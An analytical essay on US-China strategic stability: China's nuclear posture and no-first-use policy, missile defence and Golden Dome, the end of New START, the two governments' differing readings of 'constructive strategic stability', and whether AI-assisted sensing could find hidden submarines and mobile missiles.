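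Some American officials have concluded that China has dropped its no-first-use policy and wants as many nuclear weapons as the United States. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, treats both as possible but not necessarily the most likely outcome. It attributes the worst-case predictions to China's secrecy about its plans.

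### Why China hides its weapons

For decades China could not have passed the tests that American analysts applied to the Soviet Union. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), the Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang tried to explain what had deterred an attack anyway. In his account, a country could be sure of retaliating after a surprise attack if it built a very large number of weapons, kept a quiet submarine at sea at all times, held silo missiles ready to fire on warning, or kept mobile missiles moving at random. China did none of these. It relied on what Wu and others call first-strike uncertainty, the chance that some of its weapons would survive and hit back.

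An attacker who does not know how many missiles China has, or where they are, cannot be confident of destroying them all. Wu cites the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States and its allies made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed a single launcher. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw China's nuclear programme, wanted only a "rudimentary means of counter strike". In 1978 Deng Xiaoping spoke of fighting a guerrilla war with modern weapons.

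Washington and Moscow did almost the reverse. Under their treaties, they exchanged the coordinates of their silos and promised not to hide them from each other's satellites. A country with thousands of warheads loses little by this, because many would survive an attack anyway, but a country with a few dozen missiles would be giving its adversary a list of targets. When American officials ask China to be more open for the sake of stability, Chinese officials can answer, without contradicting themselves, that openness would make the balance less stable.

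It is harder to settle how much doubt about a first strike's success is enough to deter one. Wu thinks that Lieber and Press, who argued that the United States could disarm China, assumed unreasonably good American intelligence. But he thinks it is too optimistic to expect any doubt at all to deter. China's mobile missiles normally sat in garrisons, travelled with support trucks, and could fire only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" each time. He concludes that Chinese leaders set a very low bar for deterrence. China's recent nuclear expansion fits that conclusion only if its leaders think the threat has grown, or if their earlier restraint was partly due to a lack of money and technology.

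### No first use, and who should cut first

After its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any conditions, and never to use them against countries without them. Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, connects the promise to American nuclear threats in the 1950s and Soviet ones in the 1960s. He writes that Chinese strategists came to see nuclear weapons mainly as political tools for deterring nuclear war and resisting blackmail. Beijing sees a mutual promise of no first use as the most direct route to stability, since neither side would then have to fear a first strike.

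American governments have refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because they rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter conventional attacks on allies. They also point out that nobody can verify a promise about what a leader would do in a war. China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles made its own promise somewhat more credible, because a force stored that way cannot easily launch a surprise attack. If China puts more warheads on missiles that are ready to fire, other governments will have to rely more on its word, even if its policy has not changed.

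China also refuses to accept limits until the larger arsenals shrink. Its officials say the United States and Russia bear "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). China's distrust goes back decades. In 1964, Beijing called the previous year's treaty banning most nuclear tests a "big fraud" and thought the other powers had designed it to protect their monopoly, according to Rust's *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (2025).

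The dispute is hard to settle by compromise because the three arsenals are so unequal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. If China joined at the same ceiling, it could deploy about 45 times as many as it does now. A lower ceiling for China alone would commit it to permanent inferiority, and a low ceiling for all three would require the deep American and Russian cuts that China has demanded all along.

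Rust, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, also reports a more hopeful argument from Wu. Wu argues that as China's weapons become harder to destroy, China will have less need to hide them and more reason to care about accidents and misunderstandings. On this view, the build-up that alarms Washington could make China more willing to discuss reducing risks, though not cutting the number of weapons.

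### Missile defence and the motives for the build-up

A deterrent that rests on a few surviving missiles is very sensitive to missile defence. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, each with a 10 percent chance of surviving a first strike. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Suppose the attacker also has a defence that stops four out of five of the missiles fired in retaliation. Each missile's chance of surviving and getting through is then 2 percent, and the chance that at least one does so falls to about 33 percent. The country would need 100 missiles to bring that chance back up to roughly 87 percent.

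Real missiles would not succeed or fail independently, and nobody knows how well a large defence would work in a war. But a cautious planner in Beijing has to prepare for one that works well, and silos take years to build. So a planned defence can lead China to build more missiles long before it is finished.

The US missile defence reviews of 2019 and 2022 left the deterrence of a large Russian or Chinese attack to nuclear weapons, and presented homeland missile defence as protection against smaller threats such as North Korea. In January 2025 Trump ordered the project now known as Golden Dome, which is supposed to defend the country against peer adversaries as well. SIPRI cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. In *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, Rust (2026) writes that Chinese experts increasingly worry that the United States no longer cares about nuclear stability.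 Kent and Thaler's 1990 finding on nationwide defences supports their concern.

Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, thinks this military explanation is incomplete. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he argues that Xi and the people around him also value a large arsenal for its political effect. They believe that Washington is hostile because it still thinks it can hold China down, and that visible nuclear strength will persuade it to accept China's rise. Soon after Xi took over the Communist Party in 2012, he told the missile force that it supported China's status as a major power. Zhao doubts that the expansion is based on a precise calculation of military need.

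China's motive for building more missiles matters for any deal. If China only wants to be sure it can retaliate, limits on Golden Dome might slow the build-up, which should level off once China has that assurance. If China also wants status, it may keep building after that, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s. Both motives lead to more missiles for now, so outsiders cannot easily tell them apart.

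### The American argument over mutual vulnerability

In its 2010 nuclear review, the Obama administration named strategic stability with China as an aim, alongside stability with Russia, and later administrations kept inviting Beijing to talk. None formally accepted that the United States and China are mutually vulnerable, as Chinese experts have long asked them to. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, points out that neither government had defined the two terms.

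George Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar also at Carnegie, defines two countries as mutually vulnerable if neither can physically prevent the other from inflicting destruction that outweighs whatever they are fighting over. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the stakes, a difficulty that the Cold War formulas tend to obscure. If China cares about Taiwan much more than the United States does, the same exposure to destruction may restrain Washington more than Beijing.

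He still thinks Washington should acknowledge the condition, because it exists and no technology will remove it. China has the wealth to build enough weapons to overwhelm any American defence, whether or not it has done so yet. If American leaders said this openly, they and their allies would have more reason to spend on conventional forces, protecting command systems and hunting submarines, which he expects to do more good than preparing to win a nuclear war. If Beijing still refused serious talks, the United States would also have a stronger case for mobilising other countries against it.

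Matthew Costlow, an American defence analyst whom Perkovich quotes, expects that Beijing would take such a statement to mean that Washington would sacrifice any interest that conflicted with China's. He also expects it to frighten the allies who depend on American protection. Masashi Murano, a Japanese defence specialist, expects it to make China bolder with its conventional forces. The allies' fear is serious. Japan has no nuclear weapons because it relies on American ones, and a president who says that China can always destroy American cities gives the Japanese reason to ask whether he would risk those cities to protect theirs. Costlow also rejects the claim that vulnerability is simply a fact, because he thinks it depends on what a state chooses to build.

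Perkovich replies that Chinese officials already believe the United States wants military superiority and the fall of their government, so one friendly declaration would hardly make them reckless. Murano himself expects China to grow more assertive whatever Washington says. But Perkovich's reply also weakens his own case, because officials that suspicious probably wouldn't be reassured by a declaration either. That leaves the argument about third countries and about where to spend the money.

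Events have strengthened Perkovich's position on the physical question. SIPRI's estimate of the Chinese arsenal has risen from about 350 warheads in the year he wrote to 620, and China, like the Soviet Union in Kent's study, has the money and industry to keep adding more. With Golden Dome, the Trump administration is betting that new technology has shifted the costs in the defender's favour.

### How China and Russia widened the term

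American governments left "strategic stability" undefined, but China and Russia defined it in a joint statement that Xi and Putin issued in June 2016. The two leaders complained that people had treated the term as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons, and they wanted it to cover politics too. They said states should refrain from using force, respect one another's interests and stay out of one another's affairs. They also wanted states to keep their armed forces to the minimum they need and not expand alliances. They objected in particular to American missile defences in Europe and South Korea.

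In June 2019 they issued another statement, largely in response to the American withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They also addressed weapons in space and urged an extension of New START. Xi and Putin signed a third statement in Moscow in May 2025, during the visit described in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia will always remember the just feats*. In that statement they condemned Golden Dome as destabilising because it broke the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and objected to military alliances that expand towards the borders of other nuclear powers.

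Some of this is ordinary arms control. The American and Soviet statement of June 1990 also linked offence and defence, but it specified which missiles negotiators should reduce. Under the wider definition, an American alliance, an arms sale or a speech about human rights could all count as threats to strategic stability, and no treaty could settle such disputes. Russia's own conduct also fell short of the wider definition. It had annexed Crimea two years before the first statement, and was in the fourth year of a full-scale invasion of Ukraine when it signed the third.

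Xi kept up his criticism of US policy after agreeing with Trump on "strategic stability" in May 2026. On 20 May, five days after Trump's last meeting in Beijing, Xi and Putin issued another declaration there that attacked Golden Dome and the American failure to extend New START, according to Daily Excelsior's *China-Russia Joint Declaration* (2026).

### The talks of November 2023

American and Chinese officials tried discussing the subject directly in Washington in November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The Americans wanted China to be more open about its arsenal and to agree on ways to reduce risk. The Chinese side called the meeting "consultations" and, by Rust's account, stressed cooperation rather than the American idea of managing competition. The two sides made little progress. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

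Many Americans saw China's decision to stop arms control talks over Taiwan as proof that Beijing was not serious. They wanted nuclear talks kept separate from other disputes, because a channel for avoiding war is most useful when relations are bad. China has consistently refused to separate nuclear issues from the rest of the relationship, and its officials say that Washington asks for guardrails and then provokes the crises that make them necessary. Stopping the talks over Taiwan makes sense under the wide definition of stability. But that definition also makes the talks an unreliable safeguard, because they are most likely to be stopped over Taiwan, which is also the most likely cause of a war between the two countries.

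Some contact continues. In 2026, American and Chinese officials met quietly on the sidelines of international meetings to discuss US allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### New START's end and the Declaration toward Peace

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. Analysts also lost the official figures that the United States and Russia published under the treaty. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Daryl Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2026) recounts that Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement, and Trump turned him down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control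 that would include China.

Trump pressed for nuclear weapons to be on the agenda when he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They issued a "Declaration toward Peace", which Global Times' *Full text* (2026) reproduces. In the preamble they commit to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". Three of the declaration's four points are about reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, which is two sentences long, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

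All three governments published the text, and the versions differ mainly in the order of the names, as Ozimek (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. This makes it a joint statement, which the United States and China still lack on AI. But it sets no limits on weapons, gives no date for the dialogue and does not mention missile defence, no first use or mutual vulnerability. The leaders also did not explain what they meant by strategic stability. According to Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Xi spoke at the meeting of stability "in relations between major powers", which is closer to the wide definition than to the American one. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'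 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France had already repeated it in January 2022, in a fuller text. In the White House's *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), the five also affirmed that nuclear weapons should serve only to defend, deter aggression and prevent war, and Kimball points out that they named a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The promised dialogue also has a precedent in the regular one the five have held since 2010, which has produced no tangible results on arms control.

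China's position may have shifted slightly. In the remarks that Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission may not mean much, because that same morning Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. Xi also proposed a mechanism for the three powers to communicate in a crisis (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*), but the declaration does not include it.

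A treaty limiting the nuclear weapons of the United States, Russia and China would have to overcome incompatible demands over numbers as well as a lack of trust. Many American strategists want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time. If the United States insisted on as many weapons as the other two combined, and each of them insisted on as many as the United States, all three could be satisfied only if none had any. Perkovich raised a version of this problem in 2022 and expected it to take a long time to resolve.

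Smaller steps do not depend on how many weapons each side has. Countries can warn one another before they test long-range missiles, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The United States and China each have an agreement with Russia to do this, but not with each other. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes, however, that Beijing voluntarily warned Washington before its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

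## What does each government mean by "a constructive relationship of strategic stability"?

The Chinese government uses the phrase to mean a set of rules for how the United States should treat China, with Taiwan as the central issue. The Trump administration uses it mostly to mean a calmer trade relationship, in which China buys American goods and officials meet before disputes escalate. Since September the two governments have published nearly identical wording, but the phrase came from Xi, and his officials have explained it at much greater length.

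### How the wording changed during 2026

Xi introduced the phrase in his talks with Trump on 14 May. In the readout China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that day, he said he and Trump had agreed on "a new vision" for relations "over the next three years and beyond". Three years is roughly the rest of Trump's term. The White House's statement left the phrase out. According to ANI's *President Trump has "good meeting" with Chinese President* (2026), it covered market access for American businesses and the need to keep the Strait of Hormuz open to oil and gas shipments.

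The White House adopted the phrase three days later, in its fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and added a condition. According to the fact sheet, the two presidents agree that their countries should build the relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", words that were not in Xi's definition.

In September both governments added "respect" to the formula. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives China's list of results, puts the whole formula first and in quotation marks, as one would quote an agreed text. The American fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has the same three words in the same order but leaves "respect" out of its title.

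| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, Beijing | Phrase absent from the first statement | "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" |
| 17 May | The two countries "should build" it "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" | No change |
| 25–26 September, Washington | They "agreed to build" it "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | The same three words |
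| 19 November, Shenzhen | No written readout on the day | Xi says the two leaders have given it "new meaning"; both sides will map out an action plan |

Chinese officials call the phrase a *dingwei* (定位), or "positioning", their word for the official label of a relationship with another country. The foreign ministry translated this as "vision" in May, but by November the state news agency Xinhua was using "positioning", as in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The earlier translation made the phrase sound like a goal rather than a description of the existing relationship. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, told reporters in September that the new positioning reflected both the present state of relations and hopes for their improvement.

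### The Chinese reading

Xi defined "constructive strategic stability" in May as four kinds of stability. Chinese state bodies have translated two of them in more than one way. The last column comes from Xinhua's *New vision charts course for China, U.S. to get along*, published a day after the talks.

| Chinese | Foreign ministry's English | Xinhua's English |
|---|---|---|
| 合作为主的积极稳定 | positive stability with cooperation as the mainstay | the same |
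| 竞争有度的良性稳定 | healthy stability with competition within proper limits | sound stability with moderate competition |
| 分歧可控的常态稳定 | constant stability with manageable differences | the same |
| 和平可期的持久稳定 | lasting stability with expectable peace | enduring stability with promises of peace |

The foreign ministry's translations are closer to the Chinese. "Moderate competition" sounds like a description of how intense the competition is, but the original implies a line that competitors should not cross. "Promises of peace" suggests that someone has made a promise, while the Chinese means only that people can expect peace. The looser translations have still spread, and Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) used both to report what Xi told Trump at the White House in September.

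Wang explained the four stabilities after the May summit. His remarks appear in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, an issue of Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that translates Chinese official media. He began with "This is how China understands it", so he was not claiming that Trump had accepted every part. He said cooperation should make the relationship more resilient. Countries may compete, but competition should not define the relationship or become zero-sum. Relations should not swing like a roller coaster, by which he meant that governments should keep their word and not keep changing policy.

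Wang attached the conditions to the fourth kind, lasting peace. To prevent a war, he said, both sides "must abide by" the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, in which the two governments set out their positions on Taiwan and their relations. He said they must also respect each other's political systems, core interests and right to development. Chinese officials count Taiwan first among China's core interests. Xi told Trump that if the United States handled Taiwan properly, the relationship would be stable overall, and that otherwise the two countries would have clashes and even conflicts.

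None of these conditions appears in the results that both governments published. China's own eight points from September have no item on Taiwan, but in Xinhua's Chinese text of his briefing on the visit, Wang says that Xi urged the Americans to keep to the correct position of *opposing* Taiwan independence. The shorter English report, Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), omits the passage. Two months later, in China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump says only that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. That is a weaker and much older American formula, so even by the Chinese record Trump has not given Beijing the wording it wants.

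Some Chinese scholars have said more plainly what strategic stability would require of the United States. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai and attended the banquet for Trump in May, named two demands: an end to American arms sales to Taiwan and unequivocal opposition to its independence. Shen Yi, also at Fudan, called Taiwan a bottom-line issue, without which strategic stability has no foundation. He added that keeping the peace there did not mean preserving the island's present separation from China. American officials would find that hard to accept, since Washington has for decades understood stability in the Taiwan Strait to mean that neither side changes the status quo on its own.

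### Technology and supply chains

Shen also extended the phrase furthest into economics. He argued that the two countries have to prevent broken supply chains and a collapse of technological cooperation as well as military conflict, and that economic sanctions and technology blockades can upset strategic stability as missile defences can. He accused Washington of talking about stability while stretching "national security" to cover ordinary technology. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, made a similar point in a commentary under the name Zhong Sheng, which it uses for authoritative views on foreign affairs. The commentary said that competition should resemble a track meet rather than a boxing match, and that nobody should gain an advantage by tying another runner's hands and feet.

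Wang's September definitions put some of this into official language. He defined fairness partly as "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". He did not mention chips, but the phrase clearly describes, from Beijing's side, the American policy of keeping a lead in advanced computing. In the Chinese text he also complained that some forces in the United States were stretching the concept of national security and encouraging the two economies to decouple. The English report leaves that out too.

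Wu said openly that if the arrangement holds for three years, it "wins time and space for our development". *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes Beijing as wanting to prolong the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. China's talk of peace could still be sincere, because a country that wants time to build up its industry has good reason to avoid a war. But this motive suggests that China's interest in the formula could weaken once it no longer needs the time.

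### The American reading

The May fact sheet does not define strategic stability or mention Taiwan. Its opening sentence presents the summit as a way to "enhance stability and confidence for businesses and consumers around the world", and most of the rest is about trade. The White House used the word "cornerstone" for two new bodies, a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment. China also committed to purchases, including an initial 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm products through 2028.

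The September fact sheet followed the same pattern. The Board of Trade had agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. ANI's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) lists toys, small appliances and children's car seats among the American imports, and fish, timber and cosmetics among the exports. China also promised to buy coal. These commitments are easier to check than the Chinese principles because anyone can count the aircraft and the coal.

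In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of what they agreed in May. She concluded that Washington had promoted deals while Beijing had promoted a doctrine, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Trump could show voters aircraft orders before the midterm elections, and Xi gained time and an American president's apparent acceptance of his vocabulary. Liu thought the word "cornerstone" was revealing, because purchases can be delayed or reduced, while a standing body gives officials a place to bargain again. But the limit to non-sensitive goods left the hardest matters, including advanced chips, AI, Taiwan and export controls, "outside the room".

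Since Liu wrote in May, AI has become part of the relationship to some extent, through the dialogue that the leaders announced in September. That dialogue covers AI's risks and benefits, but neither government's announcement mentions chips. Her larger point still holds, though the American reading is a little wider than trade. She notes that Washington often uses "strategic stability" to mean reducing the risk of war between rivals, and the two governments' readings overlap most on this point. Rust reports that the Trump administration, particularly Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, has pressed for more robust military communication. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. China published that agreement as a supplement to its eight points.

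American commentators have read the phrase as compatible with continued rivalry. *Xi Comes to Washington*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes a relationship with a steadier "floor" and a low "ceiling", in which both governments keep taking targeted actions against each other between summits. *Trump and Xi Find Areas of Common Ground* (2026), an editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, omits "constructive" and reports an agreement on "a relationship of strategic stability". The omission may be only an editor's cut, but Chinese officials treat the word as central to the idea.

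### The quarrel over "fairness and reciprocity"

Two Chinese commentators, Wang Peng and Long Yushuai, criticized the American condition in July in *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026), published in Beijing Review, a state-run English weekly aimed at foreign readers. They argued that "fairness" and "reciprocity" sound reasonable but have a particular meaning in Washington. In their account, Americans use "fairness" when they accuse China of unfair subsidies and trade surpluses, and Trump uses "reciprocity" to mean matching another country's tariffs. They said that together the words turn a framework for living with each other into a bargain in which China must satisfy American complaints before it can have stability.

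They saw two dangers in this. Washington might start to measure stability by aircraft and soybean sales, and it might treat Taiwan as a separate issue that it could stir up without harming the rest of the relationship. They also acknowledged that accepting their own side's version in full would oblige Washington to hold back on Taiwan, technology and alliances, "all of which run counter to current U.S. policies".

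Their objection to a one-sided revision is only partly fair. The White House added its condition in its own document, but Wang Yi had already added the communiqués and core interests in his own briefing. They are right that the American wording points towards trade. The May fact sheet puts it beside a list of purchases, while the Chinese reading does not depend on any purchase.

Two months later the Chinese government accepted both words, with "respect" in front of them, and then defined all three itself. In its definitions, respect covers sovereignty, territorial integrity and core interests, so it includes Taiwan, and reciprocity means that the two countries are equal and neither bullies the other. The Chinese translation of "reciprocity", *duideng* (对等), helps explain how Beijing could accept the term, because it suggests equal standing, or matching like with like. Wang used a different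 word, *huhui* (互惠), which means reciprocity in the sense of mutual benefit, when he asked Washington in the same briefing to treat Chinese companies fairly. *Duideng* is also the usual Chinese translation for Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. An American can therefore read the agreed word as equal terms of trade, while a Chinese reader can take it as recognition of equal rank.

The phrase is an example of constructive ambiguity, wording left open so that both sides can accept it. It let two governments with very different aims publish the same sentence without settling what either must do.

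### What the phrase keeps from nuclear theory, and what it drops

The phrase keeps the most useful idea in Cold War theory, that two rivals can avoid disaster without trusting or liking each other. Shen makes this point about Washington and Moscow, whose stability never depended on ending their ideological conflict. The phrase also keeps the assumption that a war would be intolerable for both countries, and the interest in talking during a crisis. Mutual vulnerability also has an economic form. Wang said that neither country could cut the other out or prosper without it, and in 2025 each found that the other could hurt it badly, China by withholding rare earths and the United States by withholding chip technology.

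Cold War analysts could work out, at least roughly, whether a new missile made striking first more tempting. The 2026 formula has no such test because it covers the whole relationship. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) observes that the formula concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance.

It also changes what stability depends on. The stability of a nuclear balance depends on each side's forces, whatever the two governments think of each other's territorial claims. Under Wang's reading, stability depends on how the United States behaves, above all over Taiwan. Wu presents the change as an improvement. He calls the Cold War version a negative stability, which rested on frightening the other side, and wants the new one to rest on cooperation. But fear kept working when relations were bad, while cooperation is usually the first thing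 to suffer, as when China suspended the nuclear talks in 2024.

Beijing has not given up the older, nuclear meaning either. In their declaration of 20 May, Xi and Putin called Golden Dome, the American missile shield, "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to *Putin and Xi Say Trump's Plan for 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense System* (2026). If the formula includes the nuclear sense, Beijing already sees the shield as a violation of it. The White House's May fact sheet does not mention missile defence.

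### The formula of 2013

Xi had tried before to get an American president to adopt a label. In June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, he proposed to Barack Obama that the two countries build a "new type of great-power relations", with no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and cooperation that benefits both. Xi wanted to show that a rising power and an established one need not fight as historians say Athens and Sparta did. He raised almost the same idea in May 2026, when he asked whether the two countries could create "a new paradigm of major-country relations".

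Obama's officials at first tried to define the phrase themselves. In November 2013 his national security adviser, Susan Rice, said the United States wanted to put a new model of relations into practice, meaning that the two countries would manage competition and cooperate where their interests met. Three days later China declared an air defence zone over islands that Japan administers. Critics in Washington and among American allies already worried that "mutual respect" meant respect for China's territorial claims, and over the next year American officials largely stopped using the phrase. Shen concedes that American acceptance was limited, though he thinks the ideas survived in later Chinese formulas.

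The White House has been much more willing to use the 2026 phrase. It has put the phrase in writing twice, omitting only "China-U.S." before "relationship" from Beijing's version. One reason is probably that "strategic stability" was originally an American term, and the Obama administration named it as an aim with China in 2010. Another is probably that, as Rust points out, Trump's second administration has fewer officials with a settled hostility to China than his first. She calls the agreement notable and promising but warns readers not to overreact to it.

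Earlier labels for the relationship support that caution. Shen lists several, some of which Washington accepted in full joint statements, a stronger form of endorsement than matching fact sheets. In January 2011 Obama and Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, agreed on a "cooperative partnership". That November, Obama announced a shift of American military and diplomatic attention to Asia, which Beijing saw as an effort to contain China. American acceptance of a Chinese label has therefore been a poor guide to what Washington would do next.

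### Would tighter chip controls breach the formula?

The relationship was tested on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

Under the American reading, the rules breach nothing. The boards deal with non-sensitive goods, and advanced chips are highly sensitive. Fairness and reciprocity concern the terms of trade, and Washington treats chip controls as a matter of national security. An American official could admit a breach only if the rules broke a specific bargain. The most likely source of such a bargain is the trade arrangement that negotiators reached in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025 and that both governments extended this September. Washington suspended a rule extending its export blacklists to companies' subsidiaries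 as part of that arrangement, so reinstating that rule would break a promise, but the November rules are a separate measure.

Under the Chinese reading, the rules appear to breach the agreement in almost every respect. They limit a rival's development, are meant to secure an advantage that China cannot match, and treat AI as something to guard against, when Xi had asked Trump in September for the opposite. Yet Xi did not act as though the agreement had collapsed. In Shenzhen he described relations as generally stable and positive and agreed to draw up an action plan. He Weiwen, a trade specialist at a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the two sides had to manage their differences over the measures and that Washington should take concrete steps to undo the harm.

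So the two governments can treat a violation of the second kind of stability, limited competition, as a matter for the third, manageable differences. In practice the formula gives Beijing grounds to complain and ask for something in return. A large arms sale to Taiwan would be much harder to handle this way, because Wang ties Taiwan to the kind of stability that is supposed to prevent war.

Under the nuclear definition, the rules are neither stabilising nor destabilising, because a chip licence does not directly change whether either country's missiles would survive a first strike.

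The two governments could also disagree about China's rare earths. Beijing licenses exports of these metals, which American manufacturers need. Under the American reading, restricting these exports would count as a breach, since the May fact sheet lists China's undertaking to address the shortages. Chinese officials could defend the restrictions as *duideng*, an equal response to chip controls. In September the White House endorsed the formula again, while reporting in the same document that the two governments were still working to bring shipments back to what it called appropriate levels.

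## Does the nuclear idea of stability apply to AI?

The nuclear idea of stability works fairly well for AI's effects on nuclear weapons and badly for the race to build stronger AI. AI might make a first strike more tempting by helping an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers. It might also cut the time a leader has to judge whether a warning is real. Schelling's questions apply directly to both problems. The race is harder to fit into the theory because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors counted warheads, and because the best-known scheme for deterring a rival depends on a threat to attack first.

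### Can AI find hidden missiles?

A missile submarine is safe because it is hard to hear. Navies search for it mainly with passive sonar, which only listens, and a modern submarine's hum is very faint among the sounds of ships, waves and whales. An algorithm trained on many recordings can pick out patterns that a human operator would miss and combine signals from several sensors. On land, satellites can photograph the roads that mobile launchers use, but they take so many pictures that a launcher may move before analysts find it. Software that matches images with radar tracks and radio intercepts within minutes might give an attacker a location that is still correct. That would reduce the uncertainty that, in Wu's account, protected China's small force for decades.

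*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and concludes that none of them poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real improvement, and a modest one. A 2020 Australian study, *Transparent Oceans?*, suggested that staying undetected might become impossible, but it looked ahead to the 2050s, so both could be right.

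Some Chinese researchers expect more from AI. The South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese defence institute's design for an AI system that directs submarine hunts using sonar buoys dropped from helicopters, and leaves a submarine a 5 percent chance of escape. DW, the German broadcaster, cautioned that such announcements also serve as psychological warfare. Even if the figure is accurate, it seems to describe the end of a hunt, when the helicopters already know roughly where to drop their buoys. American missile submarines rely on being hard to locate in the first place, and Stefanick (2025) points out that they have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

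An attacker also has to find every submarine. Suppose a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the chance of finding each one rises to 95 percent, the chance of finding all ten rises to 60 percent. If the country had only one submarine at sea, the attacker would find its whole force 95 percent of the time. Real searches would not be independent, since a method that found one submarine would probably work on the others. The example still shows why the same improvement in detection threatens China more than the United States. China's missile submarines also operate mainly from shallow waters near Hainan, where enemy sensors locate them easily, according to DW.

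The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader high confidence in a disarming strike. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that thousands of steps in such a strike would have to work the first time, with no realistic way to test them. The defender could respond with decoys, random movement and command systems cut off from outside networks. A colleague suggested to him that countries worried about their missile submarines being detected in the ocean could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

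Fearon accepts that countermeasures to restore a secure second strike could be dangerous as well as costly. If missile defences became nearly perfect, he writes, a state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance. So AI seems more likely to damage arms-race stability than to make a disarming strike possible. If Chinese planners cannot know how well American software can find their nuclear weapons, they have reason to ask for more missiles, just as they do because of an American missile shield that does not yet exist.

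### How much time is left to decide?

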